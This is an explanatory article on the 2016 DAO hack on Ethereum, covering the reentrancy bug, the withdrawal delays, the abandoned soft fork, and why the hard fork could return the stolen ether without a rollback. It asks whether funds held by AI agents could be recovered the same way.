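# What made the 2016 DAO fork possible, and whether funds held by AI agents would allow the same

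## What was The DAO, and what happened to it in 2016?

The DAO was an investment fund that operated on Ethereum, a blockchain, in the spring and summer of 2016. A program held the fund's money and its investors voted on how to spend it, so it had no bank account or managers. On 17 June 2016, just under three weeks after the fund finished raising money, an attacker exploited a flaw in the program and moved out about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, worth roughly $55 million to $60 million at the time. Thirty-three days later, most of the Ethereum network switched to new software that took the money back and let the investors reclaim it.

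An AI agent, a program that plans and acts with little supervision, can now hold cryptocurrency and spend it without a person approving each payment. If those funds were lost or stolen, could anyone recover them, as happened with The DAO's? This question hardly arose in 2016. The answer depends on what made the first recovery possible, and understanding that requires some knowledge of how Ethereum works.

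### Ethereum in brief

A blockchain is a shared ledger. With ordinary money, a bank keeps the record of who owns what, but on a blockchain many computers each keep a copy. *Farewell to Westphalia* (Hope and Ludlow, 2025) explains, using Bitcoin as its example, that every user can be confident of reading the same record as everyone else.

Accounts on this ledger hold ether. A person's account has a private key, a long secret number, and only someone who knows the key can sign payments from the account. There is no institution to turn to if the key leaks or a payment goes to the wrong place. A smart contract also has an account, but no key. It is a program on the blockchain that can hold ether and pays it out only according to its code. Its developers cannot edit the code after they publish it, so a mistake in a contract that holds money stays there for anyone to find.

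In 2016, miners added entries to Ethereum's ledger by gathering recent transactions into a block and attaching it to the chain of earlier blocks. They added a block about every fifteen seconds and earned new ether for each one. DuPont (2017) notes in *Experiments in Algorithmic Governance*, a history of The DAO, that Bitcoin's miners mostly authenticate transactions, while Ethereum's also ran the code of the contracts that those transactions called. Since September 2022, validators, who put up ether as a deposit, have done the miners' job.

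Every computer on the network checks each new block against the same rules. The rules are software, so people can change them by agreeing to run different software. Such a change is called a fork. A soft fork only tightens the rules, for instance by refusing transactions that would move certain funds. Computers running the old software still accept the new blocks, so a soft fork works as long as most miners enforce it. A hard fork permits something the old software rejects, so anyone who does not upgrade ends up on a separate chain with its own record of who owns what.

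A hard fork can include a state change, which directly edits account balances to move ether from some accounts to another and leaves past transactions in the record. A rollback is far more drastic because it returns the chain to an earlier block and discards everything after it. Rolling back to the morning of 17 June would have cancelled every payment made on Ethereum since then, including those unrelated to The DAO.

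*EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017), Ethereum's technical document on the fork, classes it as an "irregular state change" that transferred balances and left the protocol as it was. Writers on the events of 2016 often confuse this with reversing past transactions. DuPont describes the fork as rolling back the ledger, and *The DAO hack* (Junion, 2021), an explainer on Ethereum's own website, describes it as undoing every transaction involved in the theft.

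### The fund

The DAO grew out of Slock.it, a small company that wanted to connect door locks to the blockchain so that owners could rent out their property without an intermediary. Christoph Jentzsch, the lead developer of The DAO's code, recounted its origins two months after the attack in *The History of the DAO and Lessons Learned* (Jentzsch, 2016). By his account, Slock.it first planned an ordinary token sale to pay for its own product. It then decided to give buyers a vote on how it would use the proceeds, and later full control of the money. The plan ended as a fund that would belong to its investors and treat Slock.it as one applicant among others. Such a body is called a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO. Slock.it published the code for anyone to use. Several people put copies on Ethereum straight away, and the community picked one at random, which became The DAO.

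The sale opened on 30 April 2016 and ran for 28 days. Anyone could send ether to the contract and receive DAO tokens in return. According to the DAO Wiki, a reference site on the fund, 1 ether bought 100 tokens for the first fourteen days. The price of 100 tokens then rose by 0.05 ether a day for ten days and stayed at 1.5 ether for the last four. DuPont calls the rising price a masterful sales tactic because it pressed people to buy early. The official reason was to reward the first investors for taking greater risk.

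A token gave its holder a vote and a share in the fund. Companies that wanted money would submit a proposal, with a smart contract setting out the terms. If enough holders voted and a majority approved, The DAO would pay the ether automatically. The only human check was the curators, twelve volunteers from the Ethereum community, including Ethereum's inventor, Vitalik Buterin. They kept the list of addresses that could receive ether from the fund, and only they could add to it. Slock.it's own smart-lock project had the most support among the early ideas, but according to DuPont, no project had been formally proposed when the attack came, so practically all the money was still in one place.

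Because votes were weighted by share, holders of more than half the tokens could vote to pay the whole fund to themselves. As a safeguard, a holder who disagreed with the majority could split off, taking a proportional part of the ether to a new contract with the same code, called a child DAO. DAO Wiki's *How to split the DAO* gives the risk of a majority robbing a minority as the main reason for the mechanism, and warns that a split permanently destroys the holder's tokens. Splitting, which the attacker used, was also the ordinary way to get money out, since The DAO had no simple withdrawal. A holder could split off alone and then, after some waiting periods, have the child DAO pay the ether to a personal account.

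### How much it raised, and from whom

Sources give anything from 11.5 million to 12.7 million ether for the sale, mostly because they count different things. DuPont reports that buyers paid in 11,994,260.98 ether, about 14 percent of all the ether in existence. Buyers in the second half of the sale paid more than 1 ether for 100 tokens, and the surplus went to a separate account, the "extra balance", rather than the main contract. According to the DAO Wiki, the main contract held 11,727,783 ether in June.

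The figure of 11.5 million probably comes from counting tokens. *hardfork spec* (gavofyork, 2016) is a draft of the fork's terms, written in July by a developer using that pseudonym. It gives a token supply equivalent to 11,538,166 ether at the basic rate of 100 tokens to 1 ether. Adding the extra balance and the ether in the child DAOs brings the draft's total to refund to 11,898,334 ether. The token count is lower than the June balance, perhaps because some holders had split off in the meantime, which destroyed their tokens. Junion's 12.7 million matches none of these counts and looks like a mistake. About 12 million is the best round figure for the money raised.

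Dollar figures for the fund vary more because the price of ether was changing. Jentzsch values the fund at roughly $150 million when the sale closed. DuPont's history gives $250 million, which is closer to the fund's value just before the attack, when ether traded at about $20.

Nobody knows exactly how many people invested. Reports from around 20 May, with a week of the sale left, put the number at 11,000, and later counts are 18,000 or more. DuPont estimates 10,000 to 20,000. The range is unlikely to narrow much because the ledger shows addresses rather than people. One investor can use several addresses, and an exchange can hold many customers' tokens at a single address.

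### The bug

The flaw was in the order in which the split function did its work. Take a holder with 1,000 tokens, which carry a right to 10 ether. An honest split ran as follows:

1. The contract read the holder's token balance and worked out the share: 10 ether.
2. It moved 10 ether to the child DAO.
3. It paid the holder any reward due from the fund's earlier investments.
4. It set the holder's token balance to zero.

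The attacker exploited step 3. A smart contract can run code when it receives ether, and a token holder could be a smart contract. The attacker wrote one that called the split function again when it received the reward payment. The first split was still waiting for that payment to finish, so the token balance was still 1,000. The DAO's contract therefore calculated a share of 10 ether again, moved another 10 ether to the child DAO, and made another reward payment, which triggered a third split. After three rounds, 30 ether had left the fund on a claim to 10, and after thirty rounds, 300 had. Step 4 ran only when the attacker let the chain of calls end.

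Programmers call this a recursive call, or reentrancy. *Ten years after Ethereum’s DAO disaster, it’s time to try again* (Sirer, 2026) compares it to a cash machine that hands over money before deducting it from the account, so a customer can ask again before the deduction.

*Analysis of the DAO exploit* (Daian, 2016), the most detailed reconstruction, adds two points that explain the scale of the theft. First, the contract made the reward payment even when the amount was zero, so the attack worked although the fund had not yet earned any rewards. Second, the attacker found a way to repeat the attack. Ethereum's limit on calls within calls should have held each attack to about thirty times the proper share, after which step 4 would have wiped out the attacker's tokens. But the attacker transferred the tokens to a second account just before the chain of calls ended, so step 4 zeroed an account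 that was already empty. The attacker then moved the tokens back and could begin again with the full balance.

Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), a blog post from the day of the attack, points out that the problem was already known from an earlier audit of Ethereum. In May, Sirer, then a computer scientist at Cornell, and two colleagues had publicly called for The DAO to be put on hold, though DuPont notes that their paper dealt mainly with risks in voting and incentives, not errors in the code. In the second week of June, Slock.it fixed the function that paid out rewards, but only in the next version of the software, and the money was still in the old one.

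Daian's analysis gives good reason to doubt Junion's belief that this small correction could have prevented the attack. The new version recorded the reward before paying it, but the split function still updated the holder's token balance last, so an attacker could still have re-entered it. Daian suggests that reviewers tended to check one function at a time, but this flaw lay in how two functions worked together.

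### From the attack to the fork

The attack began on 17 June. The attacker had opened a split proposal more than a week earlier under the title "Lonely, so Lonely", and nobody else had joined it. The drain stopped after about six hours, with some 30 percent of the fund gone. The only reason Junion gives for the halt is that the transactions began to fail. Early reports put the loss at a little over 2 million ether, but the total came to about 3.6 million.

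The attacker now controlled the child DAO that held the ether, but its code did not yet allow withdrawals. The same day, Buterin (2016) told the community in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* that the attacker could not withdraw any ether for about 27 days. He also announced a proposal for a soft fork that would block any transaction taking ether out of The DAO or its child DAOs, and stressed that the proposal involved no rollback.

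Most of the fund was still in the original contract, which still had the same bug. From 21 June, as smaller attacks began, volunteers calling themselves Robin Hood used the bug to drain the rest before anyone else could. By Junion's account, they moved about 7.2 million ether to a child DAO for safekeeping. Meanwhile, developers abandoned the soft fork before it took effect, which left a hard fork as the remaining way to return the money to everyone who had bought tokens.

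By mid-July, Wilcke (2016) had published the fork's terms in *To fork or not to fork*, on the blog of the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit behind much of Ethereum's development. He wrote that "no decision is the right one". The fork would move the ether in The DAO and its child DAOs to a new contract, where token holders could exchange every 100 DAO tokens for 1 ether.

The hard fork took effect on 20 July, at block 1,920,000. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that it had moved the attacker's and the volunteers' shares, about 12 million ether in total, to the recovery contract, and that token holders had already collected about 4.5 million of it.

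A minority refused the change and continued running the old software. On their chain, the fork never happened and the attacker kept the 3.6 million coins. That chain still exists as Ethereum Classic, although Sirer puts its market value at far less than 1 percent of Ethereum's.

Four features of the episode may explain the rescue. The fund's code delayed withdrawals, which held the stolen ether in place. The loss came through a single, identifiable exploit. The community that had to agree on a response was small, and a few people held much of the influence in it. The DAO also held a large share of all the ether in existence.

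## How much time did the withdrawal delay give?

The attacker could not have taken the ether out of The DAO's contracts before 31 August, 75 days after the theft. The 27 days that Buterin announced were only the first of several waiting periods. On their own they would have been almost a week too short, because the fork came on day 33. The developers worried more about an earlier date, 21 July. From then on the attacker could have moved the ether into a new contract, which would have made a fork much harder to target. The fork took place about a day before that date.

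### The waiting periods in the code

The DAO's source code, available on Etherscan (a site for browsing Ethereum's ledger), sets three periods. A proposal to split needs at least one week of debate, and a proposal to pay someone needs at least two. The third period is the creation window, the 27 days after a split during which the new child DAO rejects every proposal, whether to pay or to split again.

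The attacker's child DAO dated from 17 June, so its creation window closed on 14 July. The attacker could make proposals from that day but still could not withdraw anything. A payment proposal made that morning would have needed two more weeks of debate, until 28 July. Junion therefore counts 41 days between the attack and the earliest payout.

That count is right only if the attacker was the child DAO's curator. Every split proposal names a curator for the new child DAO, and only the curator can approve addresses to receive its ether. At the start, only the child DAO's own address and the curator's are approved. A holder who wanted to cash out would therefore split off and name themselves curator. Ledger data posted on Ethereum Stack Exchange (2016), a question-and-answer site, indicate that the attacker instead joined split proposal 59, which had someone else as curator.

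Other accounts differ. Junion describes the attacker as the person who submitted the proposal, and Bity, a Swiss cryptocurrency exchange, calls the attacker the child DAO's sole curator in its guide *Understanding The DAO hack in 10 questions* (2019). The ledger data are more convincing, partly because the attacker later split a second time, which a curator would not have needed to do.

With almost all the ether in the child DAO, the attacker also had almost all its votes, but votes could not put an address on the approved list. Unless the curator helped, the attacker had to split again into a second child DAO, this time as curator, and wait through another creation window. With the shortest possible debate at each stage, the calendar looks like this:

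| Day | Date (2016) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 June | Attack begins; first child DAO created |
| 27 | 14 July | First creation window closes; attacker can make proposals |
| 33 | 20 July | Hard fork takes effect |
| 34 | 21 July | Attacker can split into a second child DAO |
| 41 | 28 July | Earliest payout if the attacker had been curator |
| 61 | 17 August | Second creation window closes |
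| 75 | 31 August | Earliest payout for an attacker who was not curator |

Motherboard's *The Biggest Hacker Whodunnit of the Summer*, based on interviews with Stephan Tual of Slock.it, also gives 21 July as the first day the attacker could split and 31 August as the last day to save most of the stolen money.

The earlier date mattered because the fork took ether from a fixed list of addresses. According to Wilcke, the developers fixed that list at block 1,880,000. The fork followed 40,000 blocks later, or about a week at fifteen seconds a block. If the attacker had split in between, the ether would have been at an address not on the list. Tual told Motherboard, "The DAO is a moving target after the 21st."

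A later fork would still have been possible, because the second child DAO would have locked the ether for at least another 41 days and the developers could have added its address to the list. But everyone on the network would have needed another software release, and the attacker could have split again in the meantime. By this count, the code gave the developers 34 days for a simple rescue, or 75 if they accepted these complications.

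Motherboard gives another deadline, 16 July, when ether could first legitimately leave The DAO's contracts. Slock.it regarded this as the last date for a "clean" fork. The fork came four days later and still collected about 12 million ether, so little can have left before then.

### Why the delay existed

The delay was meant to give token holders time to act, not to stop thieves. According to the DAO Wiki, a child DAO went through the same 27-day creation period as the original fund so that everyone who had voted for the split had time to join. In the code, the same number gave holders 27 days after the vote to carry out their split and kept the child DAO inactive for 27 days after the first of them did so. Since the first holder could split only after the vote ended, the child DAO could not start making decisions until the others' time to join had run out. The two weeks of debate before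 a payment gave token holders time to vote on it.

An honest investor who only wanted their own ether back had to wait 48 days, made up of a week of debate, a 27-day creation window and two weeks of debate on a payment to themselves. In the month before the attack, Hacking Distributed's *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on The DAO* (2016) had also criticised the exit as unsafe. Splits were public, so a hostile holder could vote for someone else's split, follow them into the child DAO and obstruct their withdrawal.

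The delay applied to the attacker because the bug was in the function that investors used to leave, which could only move ether into a child DAO. The function that paid out rewards had a similar bug, but it sent ether straight to the holder's own account. If the fund had earned any rewards, an attacker could have taken them immediately.

### The ether that the delay did not protect

The withdrawal delay applied only to the money the attacker had already taken. Anyone who had voted for a split could use the same bug to take money from the remaining 70 percent of the fund once that split's week of debate ended.

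The Robin Hood group's volunteers had the same constraint. They would have had to wait a week if they opened their own split, so they had to join one that was about to close. In Junion's account, the group first chose proposal 71, which closed a few hours after the attack. Alex Van de Sande, a designer at the Ethereum Foundation, was ready to begin when he lost his internet connection, and the group missed the deadline. He tried to gather the others again the next day, but they were busy.

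On 21 June, four days after the first attack, someone began draining small amounts of ether, apparently as a test. The group then joined proposal 78, which was close to its deadline and whose curator they had identified. Each use of the bug moved ether in proportion to the tokens held, so large investors donated about six million tokens to speed up the group's drain. Other attackers joined in, but the group drained ether faster than they did.

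Motherboard reports that 7.277 million ether arrived in one child DAO that day and another 353,000 in a second. *Revisiting “The DAO”*, a 2017 study by the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, reports that the group moved about 8.1 million into several child DAOs, roughly all the ether the first attacker had not taken.

This moved the remaining ether into a child DAO whose curator the group knew, where it too was held until a creation window closed on 18 July. The ether was much safer there but still at risk, because child DAOs had the same code as the original and therefore the same bug. A holder who got into one could vote for its next split, follow the ether into the new DAO and drain it again.

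The volunteers could also do this to the attacker, and they considered it. BitMEX describes the likely result as a "DAO war", in which each side would keep following the other into new splits. Both sides could have automated this, and the ether would have stayed locked until one gave up. According to CoinDesk's *The DAO Crisis*, Lefteris Karapetsas, Slock.it's lead technical engineer, published two proposals on 4 July to prepare for such a fight in case the hard fork failed. The first would have returned the extra balance to the original DAO. The second involved buying tokens in the attacker's child DAO.

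The counter-drain was much quicker than either fork because it needed no change to Ethereum. A few people with the right skills and enough borrowed tokens could act without asking anyone else. They were also lucky, because for four days nothing in the code prevented a competent copycat from emptying the fund.

### The failed soft fork

The developers first hoped to freeze the stolen ether and decide later what to do with it. The soft fork that Buterin had proposed was ready a week after the attack. Szilágyi (2016), in *DAO Wars*, announced it in version 1.4.8 of Geth, one of the programs people used to run Ethereum, and presented it as a way to give people more time. He noted that a second program, Parity, had a similar feature.

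Miners were to decide whether to freeze the funds by adjusting the gas limit, a setting they already controlled. Every step of computation on Ethereum costs gas, a fee that goes to the miner, and each block has a limit on how much gas its transactions can use. Supporters of the freeze would lower this limit from 4.7 million, and opponents would try to keep it up. If the limit was 4 million or less at block 1,800,000, expected around 30 June, miners with the new software would refuse any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or a child DAO. A few approved accounts could still retrieve the money for its owners. The freeze would also have applied to investors who had split off legitimately, until a later update released their ether.

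On 28 June, two days before the soft fork was due to freeze the funds, Tjaden Hess, River Keefer and Sirer showed on the blog Hacking Distributed (2016) that it would expose Ethereum to a cheap attack. Normally, the miner keeps the fee whether a transaction succeeds or fails, so flooding the network with useless work is expensive. Under the soft fork, miners would have to run some transactions to discover that they must discard them, and because those transactions would never enter a block, nobody would pay for them.

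An attacker could therefore send a transaction that began with a long calculation and ended with a forbidden call to the child DAO. The miner would run the whole calculation before reaching the call, then discard the transaction and earn nothing. Miners usually process the transactions with the highest fees first, and the attacker could offer any fee because it would never be charged. Ethereum might have produced mostly empty blocks for as long as the attack lasted. No one would have lost ether directly, but contracts across the network would have slowed or stopped.

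The three considered several repairs:

- **Inspecting the code first.** Miners could search each transaction for the forbidden address before running it. An attacker could easily disguise the address, and no general method can predict what every possible program will do without running it.
- **Testing transactions on the way to miners.** Other computers on the network could run each transaction before passing it on. But a transaction could check the current block number and behave innocently until it reached a miner.
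- **Lowering the gas limit or banning senders.** Both would have raised the attacker's costs without closing the hole.
- **A new transaction format.** Senders would have to declare in advance every contract that they meant to call. This might have worked, but there was no time to develop, test and release it.

The Ethereum Foundation responded the same day with *Security Alert*, in which Lange (2016) rated the danger as high. He advised miners to return to the older version or leave the freeze switched off, and suggested voting against the freeze until someone found a better solution. He added that, as far as he knew, nobody could retrieve any funds before 14 July, so there was no urgent need to block transactions. BitMEX dates the end of the soft fork to the day of the alert, and an update to Bity's guide recorded it as discarded on 30 June.

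A week later, Sirer argued in Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016) that the same problem would arise whenever a majority of miners tried to exclude transactions based on what those transactions did when run, whether or not The DAO was involved. If that is right, writing the soft fork more carefully could not have saved it, and later attempts to freeze money inside Ethereum contracts the same way would face the same problem.

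The attempt had used up eleven days, leaving 16 before the attacker could make a proposal and 23 before the attacker could split. The hard fork, a direct edit of account balances, had to happen within that time. By July, both Geth and Parity had versions of it. *Ethereum DAO hard-fork on july 20th*, a user's post on the blogging site Steemit, noted that the planned date fell just before the attacker could split. The fork was then planned for block 1,922,000, but the final version moved it 2,000 blocks, or about eight hours, earlier.

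On 15 July, while a poll of ether holders was still open, Wilcke warned in an announcement that the change would become impractical without quick adoption. The poll closed at block 1,894,000, which left 26,000 blocks, about four and a half days, to set the default option, release the software and get it installed across the network.

### What happened where nobody intervened

The same contracts kept running with the same balances on Ethereum Classic, the chain used by those who rejected the fork. The attacker, the code and the starting date were identical, so what happened there is an unusually good check on the calendar above. The incentives were weaker, though, because the coins were worth only a fraction of ether on the main chain.

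According to Motherboard, the attacker first moved at five in the morning, Central European time, on 14 July, the day the creation window closed and before the two chains separated. The attacker opened several split proposals and, on Ethereum Classic, used one to reach a second child DAO as its curator. This child DAO needed a 27-day creation window and two weeks of debate before it could pay out, so the withdrawal date implies that it existed by 26 July at the latest. If the attacker had followed the same schedule on Ethereum, the ether would have left the listed address before a fork on 27 July.

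By August, CoinDesk's *The DAO Hacker is Getting Away* reported that Van de Sande and another Ethereum developer, Fabian Vogelsteller, agreed the attacker would probably leave with the money. Arvicco, the pseudonymous developer who had started Ethereum Classic, was the most firmly against stopping the withdrawal. BitMEX notes that the Robin Hood group could have continued the DAO war on Ethereum Classic but chose not to.

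According to Ethereum Stack Exchange data, the earliest possible time for the payout was 21:56 GMT on 5 September, 80 days after the attack and five days later than the code required. By 22:13 the attacker had withdrawn the money, and then moved it straight to another account and sent 1,000 coins to a fund for Ethereum Classic's developers. CoinDesk's *The Stolen DAO Funds Are On the Move* (2016) valued the funds at more than $5 million and said that The DAO's withdrawal rules no longer seemed to apply to them.

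The volunteers drained the main contract on 21 June into a child DAO whose curator they knew, so they did not need a second split and could expect a payout from 1 August. According to BitMEX, their coins reached an ordinary wallet on 9 August, almost four weeks before the attacker's, although the attacker had started first. Most of that difference comes from the attacker's second split. If the attacker had been curator of the first child DAO, the theft on Ethereum Classic could have been complete by the end of July.

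Selling the coins was a separate problem from withdrawing them. When the volunteers and Bity tried to exchange about 3 million of their own coins in August, the exchanges Poloniex and Kraken froze most of them. The attacker waited until late October to sell any. CoinDesk's *The Plot Thickens As DAO Attacker Trades Stolen Funds for Bitcoin* reported that the attacker then traded nearly $100,000 worth for bitcoin. By 7 December the attacker had spread about 300,000 coins over many accounts. As of November 2017, about 3.36 million had still not moved.

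A rule change on Ethereum Classic could therefore have recovered most of the money long after September 2016. But nobody could have counted on this, because after the payout the attacker could have moved all the coins in a single transaction and held back only out of caution.

### A time budget for intervention

These dates suggest a simple test for whether people can recover disputed funds. They need to finish four tasks while a rule change or a freeze can still reach the money:

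**detection + establishing what happened + agreement + building and deploying the change < response window**

Some of these tasks can run in parallel, and then only the total elapsed time counts. The test also leaves out whether anyone ought to intervene. For the hard fork of 2016, the approximate figures are:

| Task | Time taken | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Hours | People saw the drain on the public ledger while it was still running |
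| Establishing what happened | Less than a day | Buterin's first announcement identified the bug and the address holding the ether |
| Agreement | About 29 days, to 16 July | Debate, the failed soft fork and the poll on the hard fork; much of the programming went on alongside |
| Building and deploying | A further 4 to 5 days | Final release and installation across the network |
| **Total elapsed** | **33 days** | |

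The hard fork came six days too late for a 27-day response window. It came one day before the attacker could split again, at 34 days, and six weeks before the earliest payout, at 75 days. The commonly cited delay of 27 or 28 days therefore does not fully explain why the rescue worked. The debate periods and the attacker's lack of a curator's powers provided the rest of the time.

Reaching agreement took most of the 33 days, although that time is hard to separate from programming because people were arguing over software that others were still writing. Even if Buterin and his colleagues had found the bug instantly, the fork would have come perhaps only a day sooner.

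The four tasks need not all lead to a full recovery before the window closes, because a freeze can come first. The soft fork planned for 30 June would have frozen the stolen ether on day 13, well inside even the 27-day window. Miners could then have kept it frozen for as long as a majority of them wished, so the hard fork would have had no deadline. Without a workable freeze, the developers had to settle the whole dispute, including who should get the money back, before 21 July.

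## Why could the ether be returned without undoing other transactions?

The hard fork emptied 116 accounts into one and left every other balance on Ethereum unchanged. Before processing the transactions in block 1,920,000, each computer running the new software set the ether balances of The DAO, its child DAOs and their side accounts to zero and added the total to a refund contract. The ledger kept the record of the attack and all other transactions from the 33 days since. This small edit could work because nobody outside The DAO had yet received any of the ether, and The DAO's own records showed who had a claim to it.

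### What the fork changed

The DAO fork moved the ether in a list of accounts to a single destination. Most hard forks change how Ethereum works, but this one, as Detrio notes, left the format of transactions, the structure of blocks and the instructions available to contracts unchanged. The only other change was that the first ten blocks had to carry the text "dao-hard-fork", so that programs that read only block headers could tell the new chain from the old one.

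Slock.it's *Ethereum Hard Fork Specification* (2016) explains how the developers drew up the list of accounts. It contained The DAO, 57 child DAOs, and the extra balance account of each of these 58 DAOs. A single contract had created every child DAO, and Ethereum calculates a new contract's address from its creator's address and the number of contracts the creator has already made. A script of a few lines could therefore produce the whole list, and anyone could run it to check the result.

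The DAO and its child DAOs also had the same code, although the extra-balance accounts did not. Ethereum can compute a hash of a contract's code, a short fingerprint that is the same for every exact copy. Buterin gave the hash of the DAOs' shared code in his first announcement, and the abandoned soft fork would have used it to recognise The DAO and all its children.

The list included the attacker's child DAO and those created by investors who had split off legitimately. The fork took the ether from all of them, since an attacker might have joined the legitimate ones. Collecting everything and then paying it back according to The DAO's records was simpler.

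The refund contract had two main functions. Token holders used the first, which looked up the caller's balance in The DAO's token register, took the tokens and sent back 1 ether for every 100. If either half of the exchange failed, the contract cancelled both.

The second function sent money to the curators, who would deal by hand with claims that the flat rate did not cover. Late buyers had paid up to 1.5 ether for 100 tokens and wanted the difference. People who had split off had no tokens left to exchange, and those who split after the attack had received a share of a fund that was already 30 percent smaller. The contract worked out the curators' portion as follows:

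**ether in the refund contract + ether already refunded − ether due on all tokens**

When Slock.it published the specification, the listed accounts held 12,072,877 ether and token holders could claim 11,538,165, which left about 534,712 for the curators. Each refund reduced the ether held and the outstanding claims by the same amount, so the curators' share did not depend on how many people had already claimed. The curators could never withdraw ether that token holders were still entitled to collect. On the day of the fork, Buterin said the curators controlled about 463,000 ether.

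### Why it was not a rollback

Fortune (2016) called the fork "a full rollback of the malicious DAO transactions", and people still describe it that way. *Secure-by-design smart contract based on dataflow implementations* (Casale-Brunet and Mattavelli, 2023) goes further and states that the fork invalidated the blocks containing the attack, as if The DAO's contract had never been published.

The fork left The DAO's original contract in place, along with the token trades made after the attack. This is evident from the refund contract, which looked up each holder's tokens in the original contract, at its original address, and accepted tokens that people had bought after the attack.

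Some of the confusion comes from Ethereum's own documents. One version of Ethereum's technical specification correctly calls the change an irregular transition, but adds that it "essentially rewrote the history" of the network. The Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.forks.dao_fork* more accurately describes the change as a transfer of ether from a list of accounts into the refund contract.

A real rollback to 17 June would have discarded about 190,000 blocks. Blockchains can be rolled back. Bitcoin's users did this in 2010 after an inflation bug, according to Blockworks' *The Ethereum ‘rollback’ idea was a joke*.

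Ethereum's way of keeping records made it easier to return the ether without undoing other transactions. The journalist Laura Shin explained how it differs from Bitcoin's in DL News' *Bybit’s $1.5bn loss rekindles Ethereum blockchain rollback chatter, critics say unlikely*. Ethereum keeps a running balance for each account, which a fork can change directly. Bitcoin's ledger links each payment to the earlier payments that supplied the coins, so reversing one means undoing the payments that followed.

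However, a Bitcoin fork could also reassign coins that had not moved since a theft, and editing an Ethereum balance can still hurt someone who has since been paid from it. Ethereum's design made the edit simple to program, but the edit was harmless to others only because the ether had stayed put.

The fork didn't reduce the balances of people with no connection to The DAO, but it did create extra work for some of them. Buterin (2016) explained in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that because a minority kept the old chain going, everyone who had owned ether before block 1,920,000 now owned coins on both chains. A payment signed for one chain was also valid on the other, so a recipient could copy it across and collect twice. Buterin advised anyone who wanted to use their coins on the old chain to separate them first with a special contract.

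### The act, the funds and the owners

People can return stolen funds through a state change without identifying the thief, but they have to identify the theft, the accounts that hold the funds and the owners who should get them back.

The attack was easy to recognise in 2016 because one bug accounted for the whole loss and the attacker's repeated calls were recorded on the public ledger.

It could have been much less clear that something had gone wrong. *Thinking About Smart Contract Security* (Buterin, 2016), published two days after the attack, included a list of known contract failures that the community had compiled. The DAO was listed twice, first for reentrancy and then for weaknesses in its voting and incentives so subtle that people disagreed about whether they were bugs. If the money had left through one of those weaknesses, for instance in a payment that passed because most holders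 did not vote, the developers would have had to argue about whether anything had gone wrong before they could discuss how to fix it.

The funds were also easy to find. On the evening of the attack, SiliconANGLE (2016) reported that the attacker's address held 3,641,694 ether. The waiting periods kept the ether in The DAO's contracts, and nobody had bought any of it, borrowed it or accepted it as payment.

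Identifying the owners was a little harder. The token register listed a balance for every address, but people kept trading tokens after the attack, and the refund went to whoever held them on the day of the claim. An investor who panicked and sold at a low price on 18 June therefore got nothing from the fork, while the buyer could collect the full refund.

Hacking Distributed's *How the Ethereum Hard Fork Can Fail* (2016), published the day before the fork, describes an alternative its author had suggested to the developers, which was to copy the token balances at a chosen block and pay only the addresses on that list. Tokens bought later would have carried no right to a refund, so late buyers would have lost out instead of panicked sellers. The developers preferred the existing register because it was simple, let trading continue and did not require anyone to compile a list that others would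 have to trust.

The author mainly worried that this refund method relied on code that had already failed once. If someone found a way to forge DAO tokens, they could exchange them for real ether, and about $115 million was at stake. They would also have a reason to keep the flaw secret until the refunds began. Buterin replied by outlining a proof that nobody could forge the tokens. This reassured the author, who still preferred a fixed list.

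The ether could be returned without identifying the attacker. Bity reported that nobody in the Ethereum community seemed to know who had carried out the attack, only that the attacker had been careful and had used ether from an account at ShapeShift, a cryptocurrency exchange service. The fork did not require the attacker's private key or cooperation. The refund contract did not check its callers' identities, so an attacker who still had DAO tokens could have exchanged them at the same rate as everyone else.

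### If the ether had dispersed

Returning the ether without undoing other transactions depended heavily on the ether staying where it was. For example, if a thief takes 100 ether from Anna and all of it is still in the thief's account, a state change can move it back to her, and only the thief loses.

Now suppose that the thief acts before anyone can agree on a fork:

- **Exchange:** The thief sells 40 ether to Ben for dollar tokens, a cryptocurrency whose issuer backs it with dollars.
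- **Loan:** The thief deposits 30 ether in a lending contract as security, borrows dollar tokens against it and never repays them.
- **Bridge:** The thief sends the last 30 ether through a bridge, a service that locks ether on Ethereum and issues matching tokens on another chain. The thief sells those tokens to Carla.

Ben, the lenders and Carla have all acted honestly. Anna is still missing 100 ether, and every way of giving it back to her now costs someone else:

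| Possible edit | Who would lose |
|---|---|
| Take 40 ether from Ben | Ben, who paid the full price |
| Take 30 ether from the lending contract | The lenders, whose loan no longer has any security |
| Take 30 ether from the bridge | Carla and others who hold the bridge's tokens, because there is too little ether to back them all |
| Create 100 new ether for Anna | Every holder of ether, slightly, while the thief keeps the proceeds |
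| Roll Ethereum back to before the theft | Everyone paid on Ethereum since then, and Carla, whose purchase on the other chain still stands |

A more careful edit could reverse Ben's purchase, giving Anna the ether and Ben his dollar tokens. But this works only while the thief still has the tokens. If the thief has spent them, someone else has accepted them in good faith, and the same problem arises with that person.

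Reversing the theft also gets harder with time. Ben may already have owned 60 ether, and Ethereum records only his total of 100, so nobody can tell which 40 came from the thief. If he then pays ten people, the fork has to take ether from what he has left or from some of them. Someone must also find out whether Ben and each later recipient knew the ether was stolen and whether they paid a fair price. Investigation can't solve the problem with the bridge, because Ethereum's users cannot edit another chain.

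The difficulty of reversing a theft with a fork depends much less on the amount stolen than on how many honest people have since dealt with the money. The fork moved about 12 million ether as easily as it could have moved 100, because none of it had passed to honest third parties. Outside The DAO's investors, only the attacker could claim to lose by the fork, and some people thought that claim had merit.

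### Was it theft?

On 18 June, the day after the attack, an open letter signed "The Attacker" appeared online, and Morris (2016) reported on it in Fortune. *Ethereum*, a post to the nettime mailing list by substance investor (2016), later reproduced it in full. The letter's writer claimed to have studied the code and found a "feature where splitting is rewarded with additional ether". The writer said that using this feature was legal and that any fork would be a seizure of rightful property, and threatened legal action against anyone who helped with one.

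The letter may well be fake. According to CryptoCoinsNews, Buterin said its cryptographic signature did not begin in any standard way, and Bity said nobody could independently confirm who wrote it. But the argument does not depend on its author. BitMEX also said the letter was not properly signed, yet thought the writer was "not necessarily wrong".

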